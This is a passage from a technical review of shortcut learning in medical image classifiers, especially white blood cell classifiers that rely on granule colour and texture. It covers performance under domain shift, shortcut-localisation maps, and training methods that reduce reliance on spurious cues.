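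### Why misleading granules can be worse than missing ones

Hiding a feature removes evidence for the correct class. A feature that looks like another class's adds evidence for the wrong one. Suppose that an invented classifier chooses between eosinophil and neutrophil by adding up log-odds from the nucleus and the granules:

| Granules of an eosinophil | From nucleus | From granules | Total | Eosinophil score |
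|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red, as in training | 0.5 | 3.0 | 3.5 | 0.97 |
| Missing | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| Pink, like a neutrophil's | 0.5 | −3.0 | −2.5 | 0.08 |

The classifier is still right when the granules are absent, though unsure, but it becomes confident in a wrong answer when they are pink. An ordinary occlusion test hides the granules, so it would predict only the result in the middle row. Measuring the effect in the last row requires recolouring them.

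If a share $r$ of the cells have misleading granules and the classifier's accuracy on them is $m$, the estimate becomes

$$A = (1-q-r)\,a + q\,b + r\,m$$

If 20% of the cells in the first invented case had no granules and 10% had misleading ones, with $m = 0.05$, the expected accuracy would be 0.80 instead of 0.85, even though the share of affected cells would still be 30%.

The automated analysers that hospitals use for routine blood counts make both kinds of error. Many of these machines pass cells through a laser beam and measure the scattered light, and granules increase the amount scattered sideways. *Multidimensional Tracing of Error Sources and Structured Corrective Strategies for Leukocyte Count* (Deng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reviews the resulting mistakes. Analysers have counted neutrophils with few or no granules as monocytes, and eosinophils with too few granules as neutrophils.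 They have also counted neutrophils as eosinophils when a severe infection gave the neutrophils coarse granules, and in two patients whose neutrophils developed coarse orange-red granules after treatment with a drug that stimulates neutrophil production.

These machines are only an analogy for an image classifier. Some of the neutrophils they counted as monocytes also had abnormal nuclei, so missing granules may not have been the only cause. But the eosinophils show that a missing feature can also be misleading. When a machine measures sideways scatter, an eosinophil without granules gives a reading similar to a neutrophil's. An image classifier may likewise treat cytoplasm without granules as positive evidence for a monocyte.

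### What changes granules and chromatin

Granules and chromatin can change because of the laboratory, the camera or the patient.

| Cause | Effect on granules | Effect on chromatin |
|---|---|---|
| Stain | they fade, wash out or change colour | it looks paler or denser |
| Focus | small dots fade or merge | the fine mesh becomes smooth |
| Resolution | they shrink to a pixel or two | only the large clumps remain |
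| Compression | their colour bleeds into the cytoplasm | block edges can add false texture |
| Disease | they become fewer, coarser or differently coloured | it can clump abnormally |

A change of stain mainly affects the recognition of features defined by colour. Tsutsui and colleagues tried their attribute predictor on a few published images of cells from Covid-19 patients, stained differently from the Barcelona cells. The predictor sometimes got the colour of the cytoplasm wrong, but in most cases it was right about attributes that depend less on colour, such as vacuoles. A different stain would probably cause errors in granule colour too.

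Blur affects small features most. If a granule is a smooth spot with standard deviation $s$ and the blur has standard deviation $\sigma$, the contrast at the centre of the granule falls to

$$\frac{s^2}{s^2+\sigma^2}$$

of its original value. For a granule about 5 pixels wide, $s$ is about 2.1. A blur of 1 pixel leaves 82% of the contrast and a blur of 3 pixels leaves 33%, while the middle of an evenly coloured nucleus 80 pixels wide hardly changes.

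The WBCBench competition used blurs in this range. *WBCBench 2026* (Tian, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes 55,012 images from 493 patients at one hospital. The organisers artificially degraded most of them with blur, noise and changes of colour and brightness. The best entry reached a macro F1 of 0.777 over 13 cell types. Yet the ten best entries had an average F1 of 0.97 for both eosinophils and basophils, the types with the most distinctive granules, compared with 0.50 for promyelocytes and 0.42 for band neutrophils. Band neutrophils are immature cells that look like both their neighbours in development. Tian and colleagues conclude that rare classes and ambiguous cells were a bigger problem than the degradation alone.

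This is encouraging for granules but weak evidence about a new hospital. All the cells had the same stain, 80% of the test images were untouched or only mildly degraded, and the training images included the same kinds of damage. The organisers also left out JPEG compression to avoid unrealistic artefacts, although laboratories use it and Romano and colleagues stored their images as JPEGs. JPEG often keeps colour at half the resolution of brightness, so a granule 5 pixels wide may have only two or three colour values across it.

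Image resolution varies between collections even before any resizing. In *Neural Cellular Automata for Lightweight, Robust and Explainable Classification*, Deutges, Sadafi and colleagues (2024) used three collections in which a granule one micrometre wide would cover about 14, 12 and 10 pixels. They shrank every image to 64 by 64 pixels, which left about 2 pixels per granule. The collections still differed in scale, so a cell 12 micrometres wide would be 26 pixels across in one and 21 in another.

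A larger input can help a little. When Sharma and Tapadiva ran three versions of DinoBloom at 518 pixels instead of 224, macro F1 on one external collection rose by 0.02 to 0.07. The gain may not come from finer granule detail, since the images used to train the classifiers were only 224 pixels wide.

Training images can also contain a feature that ordinary samples lack. In *Multi-label versus multi-class classification of blood cells and their aggregates*, Zingman, Abuhattum and colleagues (2026) used fluorescent markers to identify the type of each cell in their training set. They suspect that the markers activated some white cells and changed how those cells looked. Their classifiers did somewhat worse on cells without markers, particularly monocytes, but the operators and device settings had also changed.

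### Results on external data

Most blood cell classifiers, including some designed to use the structure of the cell, do much worse on external data. Tsutsui and colleagues built a structure-aware model that encodes the nucleus, cytoplasm and other parts of the image separately. Tavakoli, Ghaffari and Mousavi Kouzehkanan (2021), in *Generalizability in White Blood Cells' Classification Problem*, gave a network the outline of the nucleus along with the colour image.

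Deltadahl and colleagues compared CytoDiffusion with several conventional networks, including the vision transformer ViT-B/16. Deutges and colleagues tested a neural cellular automaton, a small network that repeatedly updates each pixel from its immediate neighbours, against ResNeXt, a much larger convolutional network. The table also includes Sharma and Tapadiva's results for the largest version of DinoBloom. Balanced accuracy is the mean recall across classes.

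| Classifier | Training images | Measure | Same source | External data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structure-aware model | Barcelona | macro F1 | 0.997 | 0.564 (Raabin), 0.742 (SciRep) |
| DinoBloom-L | Barcelona | macro F1 | 0.997 | 0.648 (Munich hospital), 0.552 (Munich laboratory), 0.385 (Raabin) |
| CytoDiffusion | Raabin | balanced accuracy | 0.979 | 0.984 (Test-B), 0.859 (LISC) |
| ViT-B/16 | Raabin | balanced accuracy | 0.973 | 0.968 (Test-B), 0.623 (LISC) |
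| Network with nuclear outlines | Raabin | accuracy | 0.940 | 0.516 (LISC) |
| Neural cellular automaton | Munich hospital | accuracy | 0.926 | 0.439 (Barcelona), 0.243 (in-house images) |
| ResNeXt | Munich hospital | accuracy | 0.961 | 0.081 (Barcelona), 0.295 (in-house images) |

None of these drops shows which feature the classifier lost. The structure-aware model depends on a second network to find the parts of the cell, and that network was also trained only on Barcelona images, so poor outlines could explain part of the model's drop. The network by Tavakoli and colleagues received the full colour image as well as the shape of the nucleus, so it could still rely on colour.

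CytoDiffusion did as well on Test-B as on images from the original source, even though the Test-B images came from a different camera and microscope than the training images. On LISC, which also used a different stain, its balanced accuracy was 12 points lower. ViT-B/16 lost less than one point on Test-B and 35 on LISC. The stain is the obvious explanation for the drops on LISC, but LISC is a separate collection of only about 250 cells, so other differences could have contributed.

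Sharma and Tapadiva's results complicate this explanation. Artificial changes of stain barely affected DinoBloom, yet it did badly on images from the Munich laboratory. Artificial changes may imitate real ones poorly, since a real stain can fade the granules without changing the nucleus. Or the poor results may have another cause. From the internal representations of 11 networks, a simple classifier identified a cell's collection 99.7% of the time on average, but its type only 89.1% of the time. Removing the three directions that best separated the collections, then retraining the classifier on the Barcelona images, raised the average macro F1 on external data by 0.063 without lowering it on the Barcelona images. The original classifiers had evidently relied partly on information tied to the source, though this explains only a small part of their drop in performance on external data.

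The pattern of errors is more informative than the total. On the Munich laboratory's images, the medium-sized DinoBloom labelled 45% of eosinophils as neutrophils, which is what one would expect if their red granules had faded. But missing granules can't explain why it also mistook most lymphocytes for neutrophils. DINOv2, given the same images, tended to mistake eosinophils for basophils instead. (These images were not entirely new to DinoBloom, whose pretraining had included all three external collections.)

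Accuracy can also change between test sets because one contains more difficult cells than the other. Half of the Munich hospital images used by Deutges and colleagues came from patients with acute myeloid leukaemia, while the Barcelona images came from healthy people. The cellular automaton also reached 92.6% on images in which a granule was about 2 pixels wide, so it can't have needed much granule detail to classify images from the hospital it was trained on. Something else, such as colour or scale, was probably the main cause of its fall to 43.9% on the Barcelona images.

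Batch normalisation can also cause poor results at a new hospital, whichever part of the cell the network relies on. It rescales the values inside the network, usually with averages saved from the training images. If a new camera shifts those values, the saved averages no longer fit, and the network's response to every feature may change at once. Tsutsui, Su and Wen (2023), in *Benchmarking White Blood Cell Classification Under Domain Shift*, traced ResNet's unusually poor external results to batch normalisation and found that other kinds of normalisation reduced the problem.

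Results from commercial image analysers are similarly hard to interpret. *A critical analysis of CellaVision systems in the modern hematology laboratory* cites a study at one hospital in which the analyser's first classification was right for 96% of neutrophils and lymphocytes, 66% of eosinophils and 62% of basophils. Eosinophils and basophils have the most conspicuous granules, but they are also the rarest of these cells. *Performance evaluation of the digital morphology analyser Sysmex DI-60* reports an AUC below 0.80 for basophils and suggests that their large granules hid the nucleus, in which case the presence of granules would have caused errors.

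### Connecting a drop to a feature

A drop in accuracy isn't enough to determine the formula's inputs. Accuracy would fall from 0.98 to 0.85 if 30% of the new hospital's cells lacked granules and the classifier identified 55% of those cells correctly, or if 15% lacked granules and it identified 12% of them correctly. The drop could also have nothing to do with granules.

A better design starts before the classifier reaches the new hospital. The tester measures its accuracy with the granules intact, hidden and recoloured, and writes down the accuracy these figures predict for each class. At the new hospital, haematologists then record whether each cell's granules are normal, reduced, missing or misleading, without seeing the classifier's answers. Finally, the tester compares the error rates of these groups. An invented example with 1,000 granulocytes shows why the grouping matters:

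| Cause of the fall | Accuracy, 700 cells with granules | Accuracy, 300 cells without granules | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing granules | 0.97 | 0.56 | 0.85 |
| A change affecting all cells equally | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.85 |

The comparison should use labels instead of raw scores, because scores are often much too high on external data. A tester who wants to compare log-odds can recalibrate the classifier first. Sharma and Tapadiva found that temperature scaling with 32 labelled cells from the new source reduced the average calibration error from 0.35 to 0.09.

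Tsutsui and colleagues carried out the second half of this design when they grouped an APL classifier's missed cells by cytoplasm colour. They had no earlier occlusion result to compare with the errors, so they could suspect that the classifier relied on colour but could not confirm it.

Cells without granules may come mostly from badly stained slides, where everything else looks different too. Comparing cells with and without granules on the same slide removes much of this problem. The tester can also paint normal granules into the misclassified cells, as in the experiment proposed for APL, and check whether the classifier then labels them correctly.

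Deltadahl and colleagues trained ViT-B/16 five times on the same images, and the standard deviation of its balanced accuracy across runs was 14 points on LISC, compared with 3 on Test-B. The five trained models may have learned to rely on different features. A tester could measure the granule occlusion effect in each model and check whether those with the largest effects lose the most accuracy on cells without granules, but not on other cells. Five runs are too few for this, since even with 15, a correlation below about 0.5 could easily be due to chance.

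## Whether reducing the reliance improves the classifier

If a classifier's reliance on a cue is harmful, weakening that reliance should improve its results where the cue fails and barely worsen them elsewhere. This prediction can turn out wrong, which makes it a demanding test of whether the cue is a shortcut. If removing the cue lowers accuracy everywhere, the cue was probably useful evidence. Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, tested radiology and dermatology classifiers directly for shortcut learning. In some cases, shortcut learning was not the reason a classifier did worse for certain groups of patients.

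A correction that doesn't improve the classifier is harder to interpret. The cue may have been harmless, the correction may not have reduced the network's reliance on it, or the network may have switched to another cue.

### Masking the shortcut regions

In *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups*, Achara, Manickam and colleagues (2026) built known shortcuts into five image datasets and then tried to remove their influence. In CheXpert, a chest X-ray dataset, the task was to detect pleural effusion, and 90% of the training images showed either women with effusion or men without it. In Camelyon17, a dataset of lymph node tissue images, nearly all the tumour images came from two medical centres and nearly all the normal ones from three others.

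For each collection, they trained three networks of the same design:

- an audited network, which learned the task from the skewed images;
- a reference network, which learned the same task from images with roughly equal numbers in every group;
- an attribute network, which used the balanced images to learn the patient's sex, the medical centre or whatever else served as the shortcut.

They then made a heat map for each network and each test image, divided it into a grid, averaged the values in each cell and ranked the cells. If the audited network uses the shortcut, its ranking should resemble the attribute network's in ways that the reference network's ranking doesn't explain. To check this, the program predicts the audited network's ranks from the reference network's with a straight line and keeps the errors, called residuals. It does the same for the attribute network, then correlates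 the two sets of residuals:

$$\rho = \frac{1}{R-1}\sum_{i=1}^{R} z_{1,i}\,z_{2,i}$$

Here $R$ is the number of cells, and $z_{1,i}$ and $z_{2,i}$ are the standardised residuals for cell $i$. Each product is that cell's contribution to the correlation, and the positive products form the shortcut map. Swapping the roles of the reference and attribute networks gives a task map.

A product is also positive when both networks rank a cell lower than expected, so a "shortcut region" may be one that neither network uses much. Achara and colleagues warn that the maps are not proof of what causes a prediction.

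The method extends OSCAR, which the group described in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations*. OSCAR compares the same three networks but combines all the test images into one map, which can miss a cue that appears in different places. The newer method keeps a map for each image and sorts the maps into eight recurring patterns. The OSCAR experiments gave some evidence that the correlation tracks reliance. On CheXpert, the correlation fell towards zero as the researchers added more men with effusion and women without it to the training images. Yet a simple classifier could still predict the patient's sex from the network's internal representation nearly as well as before (an AUC of 0.91 with fully balanced training, against 0.92 with the most skewed). This suggests that the network relied less on information about sex, even though its representation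 still contained it.

Achara and colleagues next covered 32 of the 256 cells in each image, choosing those with the highest shortcut values, those with the highest task values or random cells outside the main shortcut regions. They measured accuracy and the *largest performance gap*, which is the accuracy in the best group minus that in the worst. On CheXpert, the four groups are men and women with and without effusion. The table shows the results for the medical collections, using the maps based on recurring patterns. ISIC2019 is a collection of skin images. Each entry gives the change in the gap, then the change in accuracy, both in percentage points. A positive first number means the gap widened.

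| Images and network | Original gap | Shortcut regions hidden | Task regions hidden | Random regions hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CheXpert, ResNet | 41.4 | −5.9 / +0.5 | +5.4 / −4.0 | −5.7 / −1.5 |
| CheXpert, transformer | 36.9 | −7.3 / +1.1 | +21.4 / −11.3 | +23.2 / −6.5 |
| Camelyon17, ResNet | 39.8 | +9.7 / −4.1 | +14.6 / −6.2 | +1.9 / −5.9 |
| Camelyon17, transformer | 31.6 | +7.9 / −3.5 | +11.8 / −5.1 | +4.3 / −3.6 |
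| ISIC2019, ResNet | 25.0 | +2.2 / −0.3 | +6.7 / −2.5 | +15.2 / −3.6 |
| ISIC2019, transformer | 38.2 | −3.7 / +0.6 | −4.0 / −1.3 | −1.5 / −0.5 |

In all five collections, hiding the task regions lowered accuracy more than random masking did, except for the ResNet on skin images. The task maps therefore marked regions that the networks relied on.

The evidence for the shortcut maps is weaker. Hiding shortcut regions narrowed the gap for both networks on CheXpert, as expected if the diagnosis is correct, but random masking narrowed the ResNet's gap by almost the same amount. Using each image's own map instead of the recurring patterns eliminated the transformer's improvement. On Camelyon17, hiding the shortcut regions widened the gap.

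The Camelyon17 networks may still have had a shortcut despite that failure. The transformer's gap was 32 points after skewed training and only 11 after balanced training, so the skew did harm. A better explanation for the failure is that the medical centre affects the stain, colour and sharpness of the whole image, so covering an eighth of it hides some tissue but leaves the cue visible everywhere else. The tint of a blood smear would cause the same problem.

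Achara and colleagues also caution that masking itself makes the images unfamiliar. In one of their additional tests, random masking cut the ResNet's accuracy on Camelyon17 by 22 to 24 points with grid cells 4 pixels wide, compared with about 6 points with cells 14 pixels wide. Hiding the task regions on the same 4-pixel grid lowered accuracy by only 4 to 10 points. Many small holes can apparently reduce accuracy more than losing the most useful tissue, which is a risk when hiding granules.

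### Turning a cue down inside the network

To avoid putting holes in the image, Achara and colleagues also changed the signals inside the trained networks. They multiplied the signal at each location by

$$\gamma = (1-s)(1+t)$$

where $s$ and $t$ run from 0 to 1 and come from the shortcut and task maps, after removing the overlap between them. A pure shortcut location goes silent, and a pure task location doubles in strength.

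This worked better than masking. The CheXpert transformer's gap narrowed by 12.8 points and its accuracy rose by 3.2. On Camelyon17, the gap narrowed by 3.1 points for the transformer and 3.5 for the ResNet, with small gains in accuracy. Randomly shuffled maps mostly had no effect or did harm, so the locations mattered. But on the tissue and skin images, turning down the shortcut without strengthening the task regions did not reliably help, so the gains there are poor evidence that the shortcut maps marked the harmful cue.

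OSCAR's simpler version of this correction had equally uneven results. It raised a ResNet-50's accuracy in the worst group from 21% to 75% when the task was to recognise blond hair in photographs of faces and the shortcut was gender. On CheXpert, worst-group accuracy rose from 26% to 30% for the ResNet-50 and fell slightly for a second network. The researchers suggest this is because effusion, unlike hair, doesn't appear in one fixed place.

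Retraining on balanced images was more effective than the correction. After five rounds of correction, the transformer's gap was still about 17 points on CheXpert and 25 on Camelyon17, compared with 10 and 11 for the reference networks. Anyone who can make these maps has already trained a reference network and could use it instead. The correction is mainly useful for studying a classifier that has to stay as it is.

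### Training away a known shortcut

Müller and Berens compared several ways to remove a shortcut during training. They used three tasks: detecting effusion on CheXpert, again with sex as the shortcut; detecting drusen, small deposits under the retina, in eye scans with an added artificial filter pattern; and a task with handwritten digits. In training, the shortcut agreed with the label in 95% of images. They then tested the networks on balanced images and on images where the correlation was reversed.

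The simplest method, rebalancing, shows the rare combinations more often. Adversarial training rewards the network for making the shortcut unpredictable from its internal representation. The other methods split that representation into a part $z_1$ for the disease and a part $z_2$ for the shortcut, and penalise any dependence between them:

$$\text{loss} = \text{classification loss} + \lambda\, D(z_1, z_2)$$

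The methods measure the dependence $D$ differently. In the table, "sex recovered" is how often a simple classifier could identify the patient's sex from the part of the CheXpert network meant for effusion (chance is 50%).

| Training method | AUC, X-rays, balanced | AUC, X-rays, reversed | AUC, eye scans, reversed | Sex recovered | Minutes to train on X-rays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.79 | 0.46 | 0.74 | 85% | 6 |
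| Rebalancing | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.90 | 67% | 2 |
| Adversarial | 0.83 | 0.64 | 0.93 | 69% | 19 |
| Distance correlation | 0.79 | 0.49 | 0.88 | 76% | 14 |
| Distance correlation and rebalancing | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.98 | 54% | 3 |
| Mutual information | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.97 | 52% | 52 |
| Maximum mean discrepancy | 0.74 | 0.49 | 0.82 | 82% | 5 |

The ordinary X-ray network did slightly worse than chance once the correlation was reversed, and most of the corrections helped. We would expect both results if reliance on the shortcut caused the poor performance. Müller and Berens favour combining distance correlation with rebalancing, but on the X-rays the combination removed much more information about sex than rebalancing alone while improving the AUC by only 0.01.

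Maximum mean discrepancy did badly, and Müller and Berens suggest that it may be sensitive to how the features are distributed. A simpler reason may be that their penalty doesn't enforce independence. It compares the distributions of $z_1$ and $z_2$, but two identical copies of a variable have the same distribution and depend on each other completely.

The gains were largest when the shortcut was very strong. On the handwritten digits, the methods helped little until the shortcut agreed with the label in more than 85% of training images, although some methods helped on the X-rays at lower levels. None of the test sets reproduced the 95% correlation of the training images, so the benchmark doesn't show how much accuracy a hospital would lose by reducing the reliance if the shortcut still worked there.

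Müller and Berens also note that a network may move to another shortcut when it loses the first. *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately* (Khani and Liang, 2020) shows theoretically that, in linear models with more parameters than training examples, removing a spurious feature can make the model more sensitive to other spurious features. It can also lower accuracy even when the data are balanced, so a drop in accuracy after removing a cue doesn't prove that the cue was valid.

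### Better results without better heat maps

*Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization* (Viviano, Simpson and colleagues, 2019) tested on chest X-rays whether a network that fails because it looks at the wrong part of an image improves when it is made to look at the right part. Looking at the right part often didn't coincide with better performance.

In their first medical task, networks had to recognise an enlarged heart in X-rays from two hospital sources. In the skewed training set, 90% of the healthy patients came from one source and 90% of the sick ones from the other, and the test set reversed this. The second task was to detect pneumonia, with the direction of the X-ray beam as the shortcut. The researchers also ran both tasks with no correlation between the shortcut and the disease.

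The study tested five ways to discourage the networks from using anything outside a mask. The mask kept the central part of the image for the heart task and, for pneumonia, the boxes that experts had drawn around the disease. One method scrambled the pixels outside the mask in every training image. Two others pushed the network to represent an image the same way whether or not those pixels were scrambled, one by penalising the difference directly and the other through adversarial training. The last two penalised large gradients outside the mask. The table gives the AUCs.

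| Training method | Heart, source reversed | Heart, no correlation | Pneumonia, beam reversed | Pneumonia, no correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.70 | 0.93 | 0.20 | 0.76 |
| Scrambled surroundings | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Matched representations | 0.73 | 0.63 | 0.68 | 0.60 |
| Adversarial | 0.68 | 0.92 | 0.62 | 0.65 |
| Gradient penalty (GradMask) | 0.74 | 0.94 | 0.49 | 0.75 |
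| Gradient penalty (RRR) | 0.57 | 0.93 | 0.21 | 0.75 |

Several methods improved the classifier when the correlation reversed, but often made it worse when there was no shortcut to remove. Scrambling the surroundings reduced the pneumonia AUC from 0.76 to chance. Part of that loss may have come from training the network only on scrambled images and then testing it on whole ones.

The heat maps did not reliably show which networks had improved. Viviano and colleagues made the maps with two gradient methods and a sliding occlusion window, then measured how well the most important pixels overlapped with the mask. On the reversed pneumonia test, matching the representations raised the AUC from 0.20 to 0.68, but the overlap in the occlusion maps fell from 0.08 to 0.04. On the heart task with no correlation, GradMask improved the overlap, but the AUC barely changed.

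These results do not show that reliance on a shortcut is harmless. The hospital source and the beam direction change the lungs as well as the edges of an X-ray, so a mask can't remove them, and Viviano and colleagues acknowledge that a cue inside the mask may explain their findings. The training sets were also small and the shifts extreme. The researchers tuned each method on images with the reversed correlation. A hospital without such images would have trouble choosing the right settings, so its gains would probably be smaller than those reported.

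### Hiding or recolouring granules during training

A laboratory could try to reduce a classifier's reliance on granules by hiding or recolouring them in some of the training images without changing the labels. Granules would then predict the labels less reliably, which could lead the classifier to rely more on the nucleus. As of December 2026, no published study appears to have done this and measured the effect on cells with missing granules.

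The closest common practice is to adjust the stain of the whole image. *Robust White Blood Cell Classification with Stain-Normalized Decoupled Learning and Ensembling* (2026) describes a method for the WBCBench competition that converts images to a standard stain, and cites earlier work that instead varied the stain during training. Either approach may help when granules change colour, but neither can restore granules that have washed out. The competition could not test changed staining because Tian and colleagues used only one stain.

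The main risk of reducing reliance on granules is lower accuracy, because granules, unlike a patient's sex or the edge of an X-ray, are real evidence of the correct class. *White blood cell differential count of maturation stages in bone marrow smear* describes an early study that classified six types of developing marrow cell from the nucleus alone. Its two classifiers were right only 63.3% and 65.7% of the time, which the paper attributes to the loss of information from the cytoplasm. They used just four measurements, so a modern network would probably do better, but the result shows that a classifier may lose accuracy when it can't use the cytoplasm.

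An automatic search for shortcuts could make the classifier worse. *Shortcut Invariance* (Pal and Varshney, 2025) looks for directions in a network's internal representation that correlate strongly with the label, then adds noise along them during training so that the classifier depends on them less. This has the advantage of leaving the information in place. But the method could easily wrongly treat granule colour and type as shortcuts, because they correlate so strongly with the cell type. A haematologist should decide which features are valid before anyone runs the method.

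Hiding granules is likely to work better for eosinophils than for basophils, because an eosinophil usually still has its two-lobed nucleus as a clue. In a basophil, the granules cover part of the nucleus, so whoever edits the image has to make that part up, and the classifier may learn from the made-up part.

Recolouring needs limits as well. Varying the red of an eosinophil's granules within the range of real stains could help a classifier work on slides from a new laboratory. Making them as pink as a neutrophil's while keeping the eosinophil label would train it to ignore their colour altogether, leaving it to depend on the nucleus and on the shape of granules a few pixels wide. Recolouring the whole image uniformly is probably safer, because the red blood cells around the eosinophil also take up eosin and the granules could still be compared with them.

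To find out whether the training helped, the laboratory should measure accuracy separately on cells with and without visible granules. Let these accuracies be $a$ and $b$ for the ordinary classifier and $a'$ and $b'$ for the new one. If the new classifier does worse on the first group and better on the second, it has the higher overall accuracy only when the share of cells without visible granules is above

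$$q^* = \frac{a-a'}{(a-a')+(b'-b)}$$

Two invented cases show how the answer can differ between cell types:

| Cell type | With granules, before → after | Without granules, before → after | Break-even share $q^*$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eosinophil | 0.98 → 0.96 | 0.55 → 0.80 | 7% |
| Basophil | 0.98 → 0.90 | 0.40 → 0.50 | 44% |

At a hospital where 30% of both types lack visible granules, accuracy would rise from 0.85 to 0.91 for eosinophils but fall from 0.81 to 0.78 for basophils. For eosinophils, the training would have removed a fragile dependence on granules, but for basophils it would have discarded good evidence. The test should use real cells without granules from other laboratories, because a classifier trained on edited cells may only have learned to handle the edits.

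The classifier could also improve because it was trained on more varied images, rather than because it relies less on granules. *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation* (2025) reports that a network trained without any artificial shortcut still did significantly worse when the test images contained added noise. The laboratory should therefore train a third classifier on images with the same filled patches placed on clear cytoplasm. If that classifier improves as much, hiding the granules didn't cause the improvement. The patches also have to appear in lymphocytes and monocytes, so that the classifier can't use them to predict the label.

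The best evidence would come from hiding the granules in, say, 0%, 25%, 50% and 75% of the training images and training several classifiers at each level. If reliance on granules causes the errors, the occlusion effect should shrink as the percentage rises, and accuracy should improve on real cells without granules but not on other cells from the same slides. If the occlusion effect shrinks but accuracy on real cells without granules does not improve, the laboratory should keep the original classifier and look for another cause.
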